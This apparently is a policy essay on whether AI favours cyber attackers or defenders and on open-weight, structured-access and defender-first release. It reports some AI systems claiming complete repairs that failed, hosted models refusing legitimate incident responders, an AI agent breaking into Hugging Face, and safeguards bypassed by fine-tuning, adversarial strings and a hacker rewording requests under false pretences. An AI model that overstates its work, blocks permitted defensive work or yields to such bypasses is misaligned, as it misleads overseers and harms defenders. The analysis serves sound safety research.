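If AI could repair software as well as it attacks it, the backlog might be temporary. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, cites encouraging earlier evidence from BountyBench, a benchmark on which leading AI agents were notably better at patching flaws than at exploiting them. However, when a test uses public flaws, a model may have already seen the answers.

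Tobias Heldt and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, released in October 2026. They built five test environments around flaws with no published solution, including some they had privately reported and nobody had yet patched. Seven AI systems had three hours for each task. In one role they had to exploit a flaw, and in the other they had to repair the same flaw without breaking the program. Fixed scoring programs, rather than another AI model, graded each attempt from 0 to 1.

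| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three, and in two of those three no system scored above zero on repair. Three of the seven systems scored higher on repair than on attack, but mainly because they were poor at attack, where none of them scored above 0.133. Repair scores were also higher in two separate collections of cryptographic tasks.

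Heldt's team also ran three systems on 209 flaws that were already public. The first succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and the second at 167 attacks and 120 repairs. The third did better at repair than at attack, with 175 repairs and 161 attacks, though that difference could be due to chance.

The repairs were often incomplete. After a defending system stopped the original attack, at least one other attack still worked in 92 of 524 checks, though some of the checks took place while the system was still working. In a longer contest where the attacker could read each repair, the attacker won 115 of 117 rounds. That figure overstates the attacker's skill, because a repair that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker.

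Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well rather than a random sample, and half a point for an attack does not mean the same as half a point for a repair. The results therefore cannot establish that AI favors attackers in general, but they are evidence against assuming that AI will write patches as reliably as it finds flaws. In the nonpublic environments, systems claimed a complete repair in 12 cases with a known score, and nine of those repairs did not earn full marks.

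### How much of the contrast survives

The contrast between software and AI is weaker than it was in 2020 because software has become harder to defend. These figures give no reason to think that cloned voices have become easier to defend against. The backlog therefore doesn't support publishing AI research more freely. If anything, it is a reason to doubt the old rules of computer security even within computer security.

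One difference that has survived is that a software flaw can be removed, and a patch that works on one copy of a program works on the others. But software is too broad a category. A browser that updates itself every week fits Shevlane and Dafoe's description well, but Xiao and colleagues point out that medical devices and industrial control systems often have fixed maintenance windows or depend on one vendor for updates. In this respect, these systems are closer to Blaze's locks.

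Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI tends to exploit social habits, but its misuse has also spread to software. Attackers can use an AI model that finds software flaws to exploit code, but defenders can use the same model to find and fix the flaws first. Research that leads to such models might therefore help defenders more, relative to attackers, than research on imitating voices does, provided that defenders get the time and staff to use the models. This supports Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to judge each line of research rather than AI as a whole.

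Companies that make DNA to order check the orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, in a project led by Microsoft, reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could get around some of this screening software. They borrowed coordinated disclosure from software security and worked with the software's makers on patches before publishing. The patches improved detection but didn't make it complete. Researchers also have to apply for access to the team's data, a restriction that most people who publish software flaws don't impose.

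This qualifies the pessimism about pathogens, since screening DNA orders can protect people even if no vaccine exists, though only to the extent that companies actually do it. The case also supports the broader advice to take rules from more than one field, because the team combined a software-style patch with the more guarded habits of biosecurity.

The evidence on social habits mostly supports the 2020 argument. Email phishing, which tricks people into giving attackers access, fell to 6% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, and Kutscher credits improved automated controls. Telephone phishing rose to 11% and became the second most common way in. Some groups call a company's help desk and persuade the staff to get them past its login checks. Attackers seem to have moved from a channel that software can filter to one where a person has to decide whom to believe. Mandiant's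 figure does not separate cloned voices from human callers, so it is evidence that people are vulnerable to these calls, but not of how much AI contributes to them.

Institutions can sometimes protect people without changing their habit of trusting a voice on the phone. An attacker broke into a bank customer's email account and made spoofed phone calls to try to obtain a $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop it. The bank could check the payment whether or not anyone had believed the calls. This is a single case reported by the model's developer, but it is the kind of institutional remedy that Shevlane and Dafoe allowed for.

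## 2022 to 2026: the argument applied to open weights and defender-first release

Shevlane and Dafoe asked what researchers should publish. Two years later, in *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers should first ask how people get to use a model. A file of weights is information that anyone can copy, but on a suitable computer it is also a tool. A developer can let people use the tool for some purposes and not others, without handing over the file. Shevlane called this structured access. His main example was GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which OpenAI offered only through an online service. OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

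Shevlane thought that withholding part of the information was too crude for a technology with both good and bad uses. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published the model without the code that makes it write. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online had the whole chatbot. Nobody can take back published information, whereas the operator of a service can close an account or withdraw a feature. GPT-2's staged release was not structured access by this standard, because the smaller models were worse at everything, not just at misuse, and anyone who downloaded one could retrain it.

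This gave developers an option that the 2020 framework had barely considered. A publication reaches both attackers and defenders, but a service can in principle help defenders and refuse attackers, provided the developer can tell them apart.

Shevlane acknowledged that structured access also gives the developer a lot of power. He argued that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that open weights do not spread power as widely as people assume. Open weights let each person use the technology but give them no say in how others use it. For example, an employee cannot use workplace surveillance software on their boss. This is a good answer to people who want collective control of AI, but it will not satisfy someone who fears the developer more than other users.

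### Seger and colleagues on removable safeguards

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues applied Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 factors to the release of model weights in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open-sourcing ordinary software usually helps defenders, but argued that open-sourcing AI models favors attackers more than open-sourcing software does. They called this conclusion tentative because the balance varies with the model and its use. Still, they expected some highly capable models would soon be too risky to open-source, at least at first.

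Their main addition was that anyone who has a model's weights can undo its safeguards. Developers had begun filtering models' outputs and training models to refuse dangerous requests. Deleting one line of code removed Stable Diffusion's safety filter. Further training can reverse a model's refusals or teach it new dangerous skills, and it costs far less than building a model. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost Meta between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while answering a 750-word prompt cost six cents at most. Publishing the weights therefore widens the Goldilocks zone.

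Open weights can also expose closed models to attack. Researchers used open models to compute strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

Seger and colleagues changed the argument somewhat when they borrowed it. Shevlane and Dafoe worried about social habits, but most of the reasons Seger and colleagues give for expecting imperfect fixes concern flaws in the model itself, such as biases learned from its training data. Such flaws are a real problem for open models, because nobody can make users install a corrected version and an attacker will prefer the old one. This is a separate argument that could be right even if social habits were easy to change. Seger and colleagues also credit Shevlane and Dafoe with the view that the balance will tip toward offense as models become more capable, but the 2020 conclusion compared AI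 with software and did not depend on how capable the models were.

By 2026 at least one leading open model had few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and hazardous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

### The marginal-risk test

In the best-known reply, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that the danger of an open model is its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the risk from existing tools and closed models. To establish this, an analyst has to name the threat and describe both how much of it exists without open models and how people already defend against it. The analyst must then give evidence that open models add to the risk, assess how easily defenders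 could respond, and state the assumptions behind the analysis.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They assessed Seger and colleagues' analysis of cybersecurity and found no evidence that open models had contributed to any attack, and no comparison with what attackers could find on the internet or do with a closed model. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. Seger and colleagues were mostly writing about models that did not exist yet and could not have caused any incidents, so the criticism shows only that their claim about cybersecurity was unproven.

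The test does not always favor openness. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images of real people and found a considerable marginal risk, because people had already retrained open image models for this purpose and many of those models run on a phone or laptop. They found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, explicitly assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved.

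That second assumption now looks doubtful. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone using the test today would have to reassess cybersecurity.

### What to do about other people's releases

The marginal-risk test conflicts with the 2020 paper on one point, because it counts only the risk a release adds to what others have already released. Shevlane and Dafoe told researchers to disregard both what others will publish and how little a paper adds to the existing literature.

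The release of gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, shows how the test works in practice. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with open models that were already available, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in its earlier releases because a developer can do so little once the weights are out. The comparison is a reasonable way to estimate what one release will change, but the next developer can then count gpt-oss among the existing models. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5%, each looks minor, but together they raise it by 63%.

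Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that small increases can compound in this way. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, helped to write the framework. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers review the cumulative trend from time to time. They also recommend lighter checks for models well below the level of the best closed ones. Progress at closed laboratories could therefore loosen the checks on open models, though the framework also sets some fixed limits.

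Such comparisons also need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Developers could lessen both problems by reporting how a new model compares with the models available on the day of its release and with those available at a fixed earlier date. The first comparison indicates what withholding the model would achieve, and the second indicates how far the whole field has moved.

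### A model of who is delayed

Withholding a model is useful only if it delays attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a mathematical model of this condition from two factors in Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 paper: whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether defenders can use it.

Suppose a developer withholds a model and a group looks for a substitute, finding one at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is exp(−λt). Releasing the model at that point adds to the group's capability only if it has no substitute, so the expected capability added is q·exp(−λt), where q is how useful the model is to the group.

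In one of Commey's cases, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year, an average wait of five years, and defenders at a rate of 1.5 a year, an average wait of eight months. If the model is equally useful to both (q = 1), then after one year release has added 0.819 to adversaries and 0.223 to defenders. If the rates were reversed, defenders would gain more. Commey thinks this can easily happen, because a state agency may be able to steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, while the volunteers who maintain a piece of software have to wait.

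However, release can still help adversaries more than defenders when adversaries find substitutes faster. In another case they do so four times as fast, but the model is five times as useful for attack, so release adds slightly more to the adversaries (0.677 against 0.607). Opportunistic attackers gain almost the full q from a release because they have hardly any other way to get a substitute.

Commey's λ includes releases by competitors, which Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) would leave out. His model therefore estimates what one developer would achieve by holding back, given what everyone else does, rather than what the whole field should do.

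He also considers defender-first release, in which selected defenders get the model at once and the public gets it τ years later. Defenders benefit from the head start only if they have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If they deploy at a rate of μ per year, the chance of this is

μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − exp(−(μ+λ)τ)).

The first part is the chance that defenders would win the race if it had no deadline, and the second is the chance that anyone finishes before the deadline. Commey's illustrative μ is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average. The table gives the results for a one-year window and adds a slower case in which they average a year (μ = 1).

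| Average time for adversaries to find a substitute | Defenders take about 5 months | Defenders take a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (λ = 4) | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 6.5 months (λ = 1.85) | 0.57 | 0.33 |

A longer window would barely change the top row, because one side has almost certainly finished by the end of the year. Faster patching would help much more.

Commey assumed these inputs rather than estimating them from data. He compares four policies: keeping control of the model, defender-first release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each is best for some of the inputs he tried. Across 2,048 combinations, open weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% and defender-first release in 31.3%. But these shares depend heavily on the ranges he chose. When he widened the ranges, the share for keeping control rose from 18.3% to 32.3%. The model therefore cannot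 be used to settle which policy is best, but it can be used to identify what a developer would have to measure. Hardly anyone has measured those inputs.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The most prominent defender-first release so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company judged that such models could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public, but through Project Glasswing it gave access to 11 outside partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

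In an update on 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Eighteen days later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had made general release depend on its safeguards rather than on how much its partners had patched. In May, most of the serious flaws it had reported in open-source software were still unpatched.

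The value of those nine weeks therefore depends on how well the safeguards worked afterward. If they had failed completely, the defender-first window would have closed in June. With Commey's μ and an average substitute time of six and a half months, the chance that defenders deployed first would then have been about 0.30 instead of 0.57.

Project Glasswing had a different purpose from GPT-2's staged release. Many of Anthropic's partners owned or maintained the software at risk, whereas OpenAI's partners had nothing to patch. In that respect Glasswing is much closer to coordinated disclosure, although its partners received a tool for finding flaws rather than a report of one.

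OpenAI eventually published GPT-2's weights, while Anthropic kept its own models' weights private. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to its most capable models, for which security professionals can apply, so the initial head start for defenders has become a form of structured access.

Several of the first partners were among the largest technology companies, which by Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning need such help least. Starting with them was still sensible because their software runs on billions of machines, but it left most smaller defenders waiting. Anthropic did invite open-source maintainers to apply, and it donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

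### Whether withholding still matters

A head start lasts only until someone releases a comparable model without safeguards. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

The lag in cybersecurity seems to be longer. In October, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models for the research group Epoch AI and put the lag at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, had put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the later figure does not mean that the gap has grown.

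The substitute times in the table above roughly match these lags, but an attacker's wait may differ from the lag between models, because the attacker could steal a model sooner or might lack the hardware to run an open one. Lags have also been steadier than in Commey's formula, which allows a substitute to turn up on the first day, and a predictable lag is better for defender-first release. If adversaries got a substitute after exactly six and a half months, the chance that defenders deployed first would be 0.74 instead of the formula's 0.57. With exactly three months, it would be 0.46 instead of 0.38.

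Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks that nobody can keep dangerous models from criminals and that governments should harden their defenses instead. His main example is a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker told the models he was running authorized security tests. They flagged a total of ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got around those by rewording his requests.

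Uren is right that defenses need work whatever developers decide. But his example concerns routine hacking with older models, and he concedes that the open model he discusses was worse than its closed rivals at finding and exploiting flaws, so the example does not show that a delay of several months is worthless for the most capable models. It does weaken confidence in structured access, because the attacker was using hosted models with safeguards throughout.

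Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August, takes a position in between. It treats the lead of about six months as time for warning and preparation. It argues that open weights probably won't last, but opposes spending political effort on a ban now, arguing that governments will act after the first serious incident. The weakness of this plan is that a ban passed after an incident could stop the next model but couldn't recall downloaded copies of the one that caused it.

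By the end of October, a run of critical flaws that people called "Black October" had led Lambert, a commentator on open models, to reconsider his position. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described the run as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. Emergency responders were strained, but he thought this looked like "the system working".

### The case for open weights

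The best security argument for open weights is that restrictions can stop defenders without stopping attackers. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to one of its internal research models. As Commey recounts, Hugging Face's staff needed AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the requests contained real attack commands. They finished the work by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence private.

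Uren's hacker got help by lying about his purpose, while people responding to a real attack were refused. This is a serious problem for structured access. Developers can reduce it by checking who their users are in advance, as Anthropic's tiers do, but a small organization may not have applied before it is attacked. Hugging Face recommended keeping an approved open model ready for work that hosted models refuse. It did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards.

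If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, the argument becomes stronger. Withholding then takes nothing from that state and may deprive defenders of a tool. Developers also earn money from controlled access whether or not it makes anyone safer, so their own judgment that a model is too dangerous to release deserves some scrutiny. (Companies that release weights have commercial motives too.)

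Other arguments for open weights have little to do with security. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do, and that outside researchers need weights for many kinds of safety research. Astral Codex Ten argues that users can own an open model, while a hosted one remains subject to a company's rules. In July more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a letter supporting open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities.

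The security argument is weaker for small defenders because they may not be able to run the best open models. The developer of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, recommends running it on at least 64 specialized processors. The argument also works much better for software than for the social weaknesses that worried Shevlane and Dafoe. For example, a model that makes sexual images of real people is of almost no use to the victims.

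A developer can also combine defender-first release with open weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access through its online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.
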